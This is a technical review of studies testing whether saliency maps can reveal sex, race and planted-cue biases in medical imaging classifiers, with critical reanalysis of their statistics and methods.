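Haupt and colleagues used a public collection of 26,684 chest radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition. They set aside the 1,000 test images and trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on a training set that was 57% male. They trained it five times from different random seeds, then averaged the five scores and the five maps for each patient, which makes the results less dependent on a single training run.

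The network ranked men's images better than women's, with an AUROC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. The 95% interval for this gap, 0.002 to 0.091, only just excludes zero. If the gap is real, a separate threshold for women would not close it.

For the maps, the team ran Grad-CAM on whichever class the network had predicted. If the network called a patient ill, the map shows the evidence for pneumonia. If it called the patient healthy, the map shows the evidence for "normal". Segmentation software outlined the lungs, a physician checked the outlines, and the team then calculated how much of each map's total activation lay inside them:

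$$\text{in-lung share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{lungs}} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

| Test images | Men | Women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| True negatives | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| True positives | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| False negatives | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| False positives | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |

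The interval for the sex difference excludes zero for all images combined and for the true negatives. It includes zero for the false positives, the patients the auditor cares about most, because there are only 128 of them. So the evidence for a sex difference is clearest among people the network correctly called healthy. The difference is about the same size among true positives, although the network detected pneumonia almost equally well in both sexes. If women's maps differ from men's by three or four points even when the network is correct, that difference does little to explain its mistakes.

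The in-lung share is lower for false positives than for true positives, by 13 points in men and 16 points in women. The drop is therefore about 3 points larger in women, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 13. Some of the drop in both sexes would be expected without bias, because false positives lack the patch of diseased lung that patients with pneumonia usually have and that the map can highlight.

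Part of the overall difference comes from the error gap, because women had more false positives and false positives have low shares. Weighting the four outcomes by number of patients gives an overall difference of about 4.6 points, slightly more than the 3.9 that Haupt and colleagues report. If women had the same number of each outcome as men, the overall difference would be about 3.7 points.

A bigger problem is lung size. Suppose the lungs fill 40% of the image in men and 36% in women. A uniform map would then have in-lung shares of 40% and 36%, a gap about as large as the one in the study. Real maps aren't uniform, so a better check is to compare the average activation of a pixel inside the lungs with that of a pixel outside. If $s$ is the in-lung share and $a$ is the fraction of the image that the lungs fill, the ratio is

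$$\frac{s/a}{(1-s)/(1-a)}$$

With the study's shares and the invented lung areas, this gives 2.75 for men and 2.76 for women, so a network that favours lung pixels over other pixels equally in both sexes could produce the whole 3.9-point difference.

The 40% and 36% are only an illustration, and the true areas might differ by less or in the other direction. But Haupt and colleagues report the share without correcting it for lung area. They had an outline for every test image, so the correction would be easy.

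Even correcting for area might not be enough. Grad-CAM's cells are about 5 cm wide in this network, so activation from the edge of a lung spills outside its outline. The team also smoothed the maps and slightly enlarged the bright areas, which adds to the spill. Smaller lungs have more edge relative to their area, so they lose a larger share of their activation.

The test set was balanced by sex and diagnosis, but Haupt and colleagues list other factors that might vary with sex in these data, including the imaging device, the direction of the X-ray beam and the image quality. The dataset included boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia in positive cases, but the team used them only to illustrate the figures, so the study does not show which sex had the more accurate maps. Jaheen did compare the accuracy of maps between dense and other breasts.

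Haupt and colleagues are careful about most of this. They mention the spill-over and warn that an in-lung share of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the decision came from the lungs. They call the sex difference "hypothesis-generating" and say it is not causal evidence of a shortcut. They suggest it could come from breast shadows, other soft tissue, body build or effects at the image border. They write that testing these explanations would require masking regions or evening out the brightness, and other researchers have since tried cropping out the breasts. Their caution about causes seems right to me, but the lung-area example suggests an even weaker reading, because the network may not behave differently for men and women at all.

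### Explanations before and after debiasing

Haupt and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap. They retrained the network with equal numbers of sick and healthy women and men in every training batch. They also used adversarial debiasing, in which they added a second output to predict sex from the network's features and trained the features to make that prediction fail.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
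| AUROC, men / women | 0.882 / 0.837 | 0.878 / 0.851 |
| False positives, men / women | 55 / 73 | 63 / 69 |
| Cases of pneumonia detected, men / women | 205 / 200 | 215 / 201 |

The excess of false alarms in women fell by 12, from 18 to 6, but only 4 of that drop came from fewer false alarms among women. The other 8 came from more false alarms among men. The gap in sensitivity grew from 2 points to 5.6. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and do not call the new network fairer overall. They give no uncertainty intervals for the changes in the gaps, and these changes are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

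The article gives in-lung shares only for the original network. Maps from the retrained network would have made a useful test because the patients are the same, so lung size could not explain a change. Retraining brought the women's false-alarm rate closer to the men's. If the original network raised extra false alarms in women because it responded to something outside their lungs, retraining should also have brought their in-lung share closer to the men's. Such a result would still be a correlation, but it would be better evidence than a single comparison between the sexes.

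*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) compared explanations before and after debiasing, using tables of data instead of images. The 757 participants came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research cohort. The task was to distinguish the 157 people with Alzheimer's disease from the 600 with mild cognitive impairment, a less severe loss of memory and thinking. The inputs included cognitive tests, questions about daily life, genetic data and the volumes of brain regions.

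The team debiased one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, by shifting the input variables so that their distributions became more alike in women and men. Balanced accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.1%, and the debiased classifier correctly diagnosed eight people, three women and five men, whom the original had misclassified. The team used LIME to explain the predictions for these eight people. Before debiasing, no variable had a significant weight in both sexes. Afterwards, caregiving skills and shrinkage of an area in the left temporal lobe had significant weights in both. Neufang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned separate decision pathways for women and men and that debiasing brought them closer together.

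Eight people are too few to support that conclusion. The LIME comparison uses subgroups of four, so a variable can easily be significant in one sex and not the other by chance. The comparison also includes only people whose predictions changed, so their explanations had to change too, whatever happened to everyone else's. It is unclear whether this classifier was biased before debiasing, since its equalised odds difference was −0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.13.

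The SHAP analysis covers another classifier, which the team trained with adversarial debiasing and selected from 100 random seeds for its accuracy and fairness. The most important variables were a standard memory and thinking test, a score for everyday functioning, age and the volume of the medial temporal lobe. Sex was not among them, which Neufang and colleagues interpret as reduced dependence on sex. But they did not compute SHAP values separately for women and men, and a classifier can infer sex from other variables. Although the most important variables were clinically sensible, this classifier had one of the larger error gaps in the study. Its equalised odds difference was −0.165, much further from zero than that of the logistic regression before any debiasing.

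### Large performance gaps with similar maps

In two studies, the networks performed very differently between patient groups, but their averaged maps looked much the same. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 432 ADNI participants. Each age band and diagnosis had equal numbers of women and men. To reduce the effect of chance, they drew ten samples and trained five networks on each.

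Here the networks did better on women, with an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.862 for men and a sensitivity of 83.8% against 71.1%. Neither a poor threshold nor unequal numbers of men and women in the training data can explain this gap. Two of the three clinical scores showed no difference in severity between the sexes, and the third showed at most slightly more severe disease in men, which should have made men easier to diagnose.

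The team made its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the image. If $R_j$ is the relevance of a unit $j$ and $z_{ij}^+$ is the positive part of what unit $i$ contributed to it, then $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

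The shares of relevance in a map always add up to the output score. Klingenberg and colleagues then divided the relevance in each brain region by the region's size, a kind of correction that the lung comparison lacks.

On average, the maps of women and men showed no clear difference. In both sexes, relevance was high around the hippocampus, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, and the regions ranked by relevance in nearly the same order. Klingenberg and colleagues conclude that the maps reveal no clear reason for the gap. They suspect that differences between individual patients and between networks hide any difference between the sexes.

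They did find two numerical differences among the patients with Alzheimer's disease. Women had more relevance in every region, and men's relevance varied more from patient to patient, by 10% to 30% relative to the mean. They attribute women's higher relevance to the network's greater confidence, since a higher score leaves more relevance to distribute. They link the greater variation in men to evidence that the disease takes more varied forms in men.

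But confidence could also produce the variation. If a network always outputs 0 or 1 and detects a share $q$ of the patients, the standard deviation of its output divided by the mean is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. This is 0.44 for women, with $q=0.838$, and 0.64 for men, with $q=0.711$. The relative variation is 45% larger in men, even if every detected patient has the same map. Real outputs are less extreme, but the example shows that lower sensitivity alone can make men's maps look more varied. Rescaling each map to the same total before comparing the sexes would remove this effect.

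Similar averages do not rule out differences inside the network, because those differences can cancel out. In the skin-lesion networks that Özbulak and colleagues trained with only an output penalty, 63% to 78% of the sex differences in feature contributions cancelled out. Nobody has made the same calculation for the Alzheimer's networks.

Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, put a number on how similar the averaged maps are. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on 90,595 photographs from a screening programme called EyePACS. They then compared five ethnic groups. First they rescale each map so that its values add up to 1, and average the maps within each group to get $\mu_g$. The Explanation Consistency Score of two groups $g$ and $h$ is

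$$ECS(g,h) = 1 - JS(\mu_g, \mu_h)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With $m_c$ as the average of the two groups' values in cell $c$ of the map, it is

$$JS(\mu_g,\mu_h) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \mu_{g,c}\log_2\frac{\mu_{g,c}}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \mu_{h,c}\log_2\frac{\mu_{h,c}}{m_c}$$

The score is 1 if the averaged maps are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Each group's overall score is the average of its scores with the other four groups.

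| Group | Sensitivity | AUROC | Consistency, Score-CAM | Consistency, SmoothGradCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Latin American | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| African descent | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Asian | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Indian origin | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

SmoothGradCAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM is a related method that needs no gradients. Sensitivity differed by 23 points between groups, but the consistency scores differed by only 0.03 with either method. Djoumessi and Berens conclude that performance and consistency are separate aspects of a network's behaviour, and that this network relies on broadly similar visual evidence in all five groups.

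The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second depends on what a score of 0.9 means. Suppose half of the saliency in one group's maps is on the macula, the centre of the retina, and 80% is there in another group's maps. If both groups' maps have the same pattern within the macula and the same pattern outside it, the score is 0.93. So a difference that any eye doctor would notice can produce a higher score than most of the scores in the table.

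Averaging raises the score further. Suppose each patient's map marked a single cell, chosen at random from the 256 cells of a 16-by-16 map, the resolution that Djoumessi and Berens used. Two patients' maps would almost never agree, but with enough patients every group's average would be nearly uniform, and the score would be close to 1. The team measured how much individual maps resemble their own group's average. With Score-CAM, this similarity was between 0.53 and 0.57, far below the similarity between the group averages. They take the narrow range as a sign that the groups are equally varied. The low similarity also means that the average describes most patients poorly.

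Interpreting the scores requires two reference points. One is the score for an untrained network, which might also be high because all the photographs show the same round field of view. The other is the score between two random halves of the same group, which would show how high the score can go when there is no group difference. Djoumessi and Berens report neither. The second would be especially useful for the smaller groups, because averages over few maps are noisier and noise lowers the score. Among images with the mildest grade of disease, Asian patients had the lowest score (0.79, against 0.85 to 0.87 for the others), and they had only about 48 such images in the test set, compared with nearly 870 for Latin American patients.

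Djoumessi and Berens also analyzed only images that the network classified correctly, because errors can arise in many different ways. But the network missed 46% of the diseased eyes in Caucasian patients and 23% in patients of Indian origin, and these missed eyes account for the gap in sensitivity. If the network missed them because it was responding to the wrong part of the retina, the comparison excludes the maps that would show this. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

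Some of the gap probably comes from case mix. In the study, 69% of the diseased eyes in patients of Indian origin had moderate or worse disease, which is easier to see, compared with 54% in Caucasian patients. Case mix can't be the full explanation, because the figure for Asian patients was 51% and the network detected more of their disease than it did in Caucasian patients. Djoumessi and Berens also compared maps within single grades of disease and still found scores of 0.77 or more.

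Finally, they tested whether groups with less consistent maps had worse performance. The rank correlations were −0.80 for Score-CAM and −0.60 for SmoothGradCAM++, so if anything the groups with less consistent maps did better. Neither correlation was significant, but with only five groups, an exact two-sided test can reach significance at the 5% level only if the correlation is perfect. The study was therefore very unlikely to detect a link even if there was one.

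### Networks that predict sex or race

Several often-cited comparisons use networks that predict a patient's sex or race rather than a disease. Stanley, Wilms and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-related performance and explainability effects in deep learning models*, trained a network to predict sex from the brain scans of 4,547 American children aged 9 and 10. It correctly classified 90.3% of White boys but only 81.1% of Black boys. It was more accurate for Black girls (89.3%) than for White girls (86.5%).

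The team then compared saliency maps between the four groups. The maps differed most notably in brain regions that earlier research had linked to puberty. The children's scores for pubertal development also differed significantly between Black and White children of both sexes. Stanley and colleagues suggest that differences in puberty may explain why the network performed unequally.

This study is a good example of how an auditor might use maps. The researchers saw a possible cause in the maps and looked for it in data that did not come from the network. The remaining step would be to compare Black and White children at the same stage of puberty and see whether the gap in accuracy disappears. The network may also have tended to give Black children scores closer to "female", which would explain why it got more Black boys wrong and more Black girls right. If so, a different threshold might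 fix much of the problem.

The result does not carry over easily to disease classifiers. When a network's task is to predict sex, brain regions that change with puberty are legitimate evidence and should appear on the maps. An audit of a pneumonia or Alzheimer's classifier has to determine whether sex-linked features improperly affect the diagnosis. A network that predicts sex can show that such features exist in the images, but not that a diagnostic network uses them.

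The same limit applies to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), in which a network predicted sex from the retinas of people with diabetic retinopathy. In women the maps mostly highlighted the macula, while in men they highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the outer blood vessels. A network that applies one rule to everyone can produce this pattern. Suppose it computes a score for "female" by subtracting the evidence at the optic disc from the evidence at the macula. A Grad-CAM map for the answer "female" keeps only what raised that score, so it shows the macula, and a map for the answer "male" shows the optic disc. If each map explains the answer the network gave, correctly classified women and men will have different maps even though the network examines their eyes in the same way.

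Differences in body size can also make saliency maps misleading. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, trained a network to predict sex from 2,110 brain scans and reached an accuracy of 87%. The space inside the skull is on average 10% to 15% smaller in women, and the team deliberately left this difference in the images. The network was more biased for very large and very small brains than for brains in the size range where women and men overlapped. Size is a property of the whole brain, so no single region of a map can represent it. An auditor who saw a particular structure highlighted might conclude that its shape differs between the sexes, when the network was responding partly to overall brain size.

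Dibaji and colleagues chose plain gradient maps after trying Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, because the gradient maps were the most detailed and informative. A radiologist then checked that the highlighted areas made anatomical sense, but neither step tests whether the maps accurately show what the classifier relies on.

The clearest case in which saliency maps failed to locate a cue involves race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. The study became widely known through its 2022 journal version, with Judy Gichoya as first author. On chest radiographs from three sources, the networks identified Black patients with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99, and the AUROC was still at least 0.96 when the team tested each network on images from another source.

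The team made Grad-CAM maps for random cases, and five radiologists who examined them found no region that consistently informed the predictions. The researchers then covered the highlighted area of each chest radiograph with a rectangle and ran the network again. The AUROC fell only slightly and remained above 0.86, so most of the network's performance did not depend on the highlighted area.

Other experiments explain why. The team divided each radiograph into nine squares and trained new networks with one square blacked out. These networks distinguished White patients from others with an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91, whichever square was missing. Networks trained on only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88, while the worst square, at the bottom centre, gave 0.60. Limiting the brightness of bone made little difference. Networks could also predict race from images filtered so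 heavily that the radiologists on the team weren't sure they were looking at an X-ray.

So the information about race is spread over most of the image in many redundant forms. A heat map will still highlight some regions more than others, but no single location accounts for the prediction. Banerjee and colleagues also froze the features of a network trained to detect disease and found that they predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.86. This is evidence only that the network encodes race, but if it did use race for its diagnoses, there is little reason to think its maps would reveal it.

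### Using a sex predictor as a reference

An auditor can learn more from a network that predicts sex by using its maps as a reference for those of a diagnostic network. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) applied this idea, which the previous section described for chest radiographs, to Alzheimer's disease. Using ADNI scans, they trained some networks on data with a strong added link between sex and diagnosis, and others on data without it. On test images with the opposite link, the performance of the networks trained on skewed data dropped, as expected if they had learned to use sex as a shortcut.

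By eye, the researchers found it hard to see any common pattern in the Grad-CAM maps that would give the shortcut away. They therefore ranked the regions of the brain, as in the chest study. Call the rankings $r^{BI}$ for the network trained on skewed data, $r^{BA}$ for the baseline network and $r^{PA}$ for a network that predicts sex. They subtracted the baseline from each of the others,

$$B = r^{BI} - r^{BA}, \qquad P = r^{PA} - r^{BA},$$

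and calculated the correlation between $B$ and $P$. A high correlation points to a shortcut. With one type of network, ResNet50, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for two differently skewed training sets. With another, SwinTransformer, they were 0.66 and 0.67.

These numbers look impressive next to a chance level of zero, but zero is the wrong comparison. Both differences contain the same baseline ranking, so they are correlated even if the networks have nothing in common. If the three rankings are unrelated and each has variance $v$, then $B$ and $P$ each have variance $2v$ and their covariance is $v$, which gives a correlation of

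$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{2v}\,\sqrt{2v}} = 0.5$$

Three of the four correlations are not far above this. Achara and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a permutation test that accounts for the shared baseline. The test gave significant results for both types of network with the first skewed training set, but for neither type with the second.

For race, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.08. The researchers had few scans from Black participants and could not skew the training data as strongly, so the lower correlations may be due to a weaker shortcut, noisier maps or both.

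## Experiments with biases planted on purpose

An odd saliency map from a real classifier may mean that the network uses something odd or that the map is wrong. Comparing real patient groups rarely settles which, because nobody knows for certain what the network relies on.

Some researchers plant a bias by adding a cue to the training images, such as a hospital tag on most of the radiographs that show pneumonia, and then training a network on them. They check that the network uses the cue, usually by adding it to new images and counting how many predictions change. If many do, a correct saliency map has to highlight the tag.

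### Synthetic brains with a known bias

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, obtained the most favourable result for saliency maps. They generated 2,002 three-dimensional brain images by deforming a template of an average brain, using the kinds of variation found in 50 real scans. In 1,000 of the images they altered the left insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, and labelled those images diseased. They then added a second local change, the bias effect, to 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones. A network that classified brains by the bias effect alone would be right 70% of the time.

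The team made three versions of the dataset. One had no bias effect, one had it in the left putamen, next to the insula, and one had it in the opposite hemisphere. The simulated brains and their disease changes were otherwise the same in all three. The team trained its networks on each version from the same five random seeds, so any difference in the results must come from the bias effect.

The biased networks were more accurate overall, at 87.7% with the near effect and 86.8% with the far effect, compared with 84.8% without either. But their error rates differed greatly between groups. With the near effect, the networks detected about 94% of the diseased brains that had the bias effect and 74% of those that didn't. They also misclassified as diseased 27% of the healthy brains with the effect and 8% of those without it.

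The table gives the gaps between the two groups in percentage points, after subtracting the small gaps that appeared without a bias effect. It also includes two attempts to remove the bias. Reweighing gives more weight in training to the rarer combinations, such as diseased brains without the bias effect, and unlearning is meant to delete the bias from the network's internal features.

| Training | Near effect: sensitivity gap | Near effect: FPR gap | Far effect: sensitivity gap | Far effect: FPR gap |
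|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

Stanley and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on correctly classified images and measured saliency intensity in the bias region relative to the rest of the map. In the ordinary networks, both the disease region and the bias region were salient. The bias region scored higher in these networks than in those trained without the bias effect, whether the region was near the insula or far from it. After reweighing, the score fell to about the level of the unbiased networks.

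The unlearning result is the most interesting for an auditor. The method works much like the adversarial debiasing in the pneumonia study, with a second output trained to predict the bias effect. By the end of training, this output did no better than guessing, so the network would have passed a test of encoding. Yet more than half of the sensitivity gap remained for the near effect, and the maps still showed extra saliency in the bias region.

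Stanley and colleagues suspect that the features for the bias and the disease were too similar to separate. Alternatively, the second output may have been too simple to detect the bias information that remained. After Kim and colleagues had erased the linear traces of sex, for example, a small neural network could still recover it. In either case, the maps pointed to a dependence that the encoding test missed. The error rates had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps added the location.

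The same experiment also shows how a clean map can mislead, because networks that do not use the bias region can still have unequal error rates across groups. When a separate network was trained for each group, saliency in the bias region fell to about the level of the unbiased networks. But with the near effect, sensitivity was still 93% in one group and 72% in the other, and a similar gap appeared with no bias effect. The gap arose because 70% of the brains in one training set were diseased, compared with 30% in the other, so one network learned to classify far more brains as diseased.

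This setting was about as easy as an audit can get. The team knew which region to score and had twin networks, trained on the same brains without the bias, as a baseline for the scores. They tested one network design, and each biased dataset had only one bias effect, in one of two places. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, objects that the framework simulates only local deformations and changes in brightness, while real images contain many interacting biases.

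The choice of SmoothGrad probably helped as well. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, compared map methods on about 45,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They chose prediction targets whose information lies in one known region and left the images unaltered. One target was the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, minus whatever measurements of other regions could predict. When the team cut the target region out of the scans, the networks could no longer predict the target, so saliency elsewhere had to be an error.

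SmoothGrad consistently marked the right region. Grad-CAM often missed it, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted large areas unrelated to the target. On everyday photographs, however, Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse than both. A method that works on brain scans may therefore fail on chest radiographs, and vice versa.

Siegel and colleagues also compared maps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy people, using a network they had trained to predict age from brain scans. In the LRP maps, the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were more important to the network for the patients than for the healthy people, but in the SmoothGrad maps they were less important. An auditor comparing women and men could likewise get opposite answers about the same network by changing the saliency method.

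The Alzheimer's study by Klingenberg and colleagues found nearly identical LRP maps for women and men, using a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Siegel and colleagues suspect that such rules pull relevance towards high-contrast edges, such as those of the ventricles, which every brain has. If so, the network may have processed women's and men's scans more differently than the maps suggest.

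### Tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known unfavourable result. The team used hand radiographs, from which a network estimates a child's stage of bone development, and knee radiographs, from which it grades arthritis. A third dataset contained photographs of dogs. The team planted one of three cues in a single class of each dataset: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a slightly blurred background. In the hand radiographs, they added the cue to the images of children just before puberty.

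To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the team defined a spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the cue, $x^{+}$ the same image with the cue added, and $j$ the class in which the team planted it. The score is

$$SC_j = P\big(\hat{Y}(x^{+}) = j \,\mid\, \hat{Y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 hand radiographs to stages of development other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The team called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

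They then compared maps with a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. There are three main measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of an image with the cue to an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious and a normal network on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has never seen the cue would notice nothing unusual.
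- The false-alarm measure compares a normal and a spurious network on images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks guilty too.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map directly with the ideal map of the cue. These are the results for bone development:

| Measure | Cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
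|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

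In the first two rows, when a network relied on the tag, its maps resembled the ideal map fairly well. When it relied on the blur, its maps barely resembled the ideal map, although the blur changed predictions just as reliably. The maps would have given little help even to an auditor who already suspected the blur.

The last row is the most troubling because, with plain gradients, the maps of networks that ignored the tag had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map, compared with 0.65 for networks that depended on it. That difference is too small to be much help to an auditor who has only one network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, marked the tag best but also had the most false alarms. Earlier tests that randomised a network's weights showed that guided backpropagation's maps depend little on the network's later layers, which would explain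 both results.

The cause-for-concern rows are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods the similarity is only 0.35 to 0.39, so the spurious network's maps did look different from the normal one's. This difference may mean nothing, because two normal networks trained from different random seeds can also have quite different maps, and their similarity is needed as a baseline. An auditor would also need to know how much ordinary maps vary before drawing conclusions from one that looks unusual.

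To study how people respond to such explanations, the team recruited 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The team randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one that the network might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

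One explanation was a SmoothGrad map. Another gave concept scores, which measure how strongly a prediction responds to a feature that someone has defined in advance with example images, such as floppy ears or a tag. The third showed the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings, with asterisks for the results that the team reports as statistically significant:

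| Shown with the prediction | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw maps and had no warning gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, one point lower than people who saw only predictions. The maps may have made them hesitate, but they did not reject the network. The median was still 3 when people with maps were warned. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores, which tested for the cue by name, rejected the spurious network.

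Differences of one point call for caution here, because people who had a warning but no explanation gave the spurious network a 4 and the normal one a 3, when the normal one should have scored higher. The experiment also used images of dogs. Clinicians might do better with radiographs because they know which parts matter, and a later trial by Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians directly.

The study gives good evidence that a gradient-based map can confirm that a network uses a visible cue once someone suspects it. It also shows that such maps mostly miss a blur and often suggest that a network relies on a cue it ignores. The evidence that they miss a visible cue nobody suspects comes more from the participants than from the similarity scores.

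### What a trained classifier can find in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain the information even if people can't see it. They first showed that the similarity scores mean little on their own by calculating the known-signal measure for artificial heat maps. Perfect maps scored 1.000, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

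Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict from a heat map whether the network that produced it relies on a spurious correlation. The score is this second classifier's accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5 for any type of explanation, and maps made of noise scored 0.51.

The team tested this with Integrated Gradients maps on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites (flat) and 3dshapes (solid). The bias they planted was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image.

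| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The middle column is for images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the class in which the team had planted it. The classifier did better than chance on these images, although nothing in them should reveal the network's bias. On 3dshapes it was at least 98% accurate, while the researchers saw no obvious sign of the bias in the maps. They did not test other people, so the claim that humans miss the signal rests on their own inspection and on the study by Adebayo and colleagues.

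The drawback of this method is that it needs many networks. For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious networks and 100 normal ones. They trained the classifier on the maps of 70 networks from each group and tested it on the remaining 30. Maps vary so much from one training run to the next that a classifier trained on only one network of each kind would learn to recognise those two networks, which would not help it classify a third. With 70 of each, it has to learn what the spurious networks have in common.

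Two hundred training runs take little computation when the images are small pictures of shapes. They take much more for full-size radiographs, but are still possible for a research group. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks for one study. But an auditor who can train 100 networks that are free of the bias could use one of them instead of the classifier being audited.

The cue was "unknown" only in the sense that the classifier was not told where it was. The classifier still learned from networks with exactly that cue, so the experiment doesn't show that a classifier trained on tags and stripes could recognise a network that relies on breast tissue. To build a detector for breast tissue, the auditor would first need networks known to rely on it and networks known not to.

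### Planted cues in chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran a test closer to the pneumonia case. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart using CheXpert, a large public collection of chest radiographs. They added one of three artifacts to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images, and treated the test images in the same way: a hospital tag in a lower corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting band that hid the bottom of the image. The AUROC rose with the share of altered images, to almost 1 at 100%, so a standard performance test would have given the most biased networks the highest scores.

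They scored maps by how much of the cue was among the most salient pixels:

$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cue pixels in the top 10\% of the map}}{\text{all cue pixels}}$$

A map that assigned saliency at random would score about 0.1. A map loses no points for highlighting other parts of the image, because the network may use the heart as well as the tag. The team included only images where adding the cue reversed the prediction, so they knew the cue had mattered in every case.

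Of the five post-hoc methods compared, SHAP did best, while Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not the training data had contained it, which matches the false alarms in the bone study. For images, SHAP groups pixels into patches and measures how the output changes when it covers different combinations of them. This may be why it beat the gradient methods, which consider only tiny changes to the input. But LIME also works by altering patches and did less well, so that can't be the whole explanation.

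The patches also limit SHAP. It was excellent at finding the tag, which fits inside a patch, but had trouble with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking existing networks. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers SHAP too, but it concerns the worst case. A tag that reverses a prediction is close to the best case.

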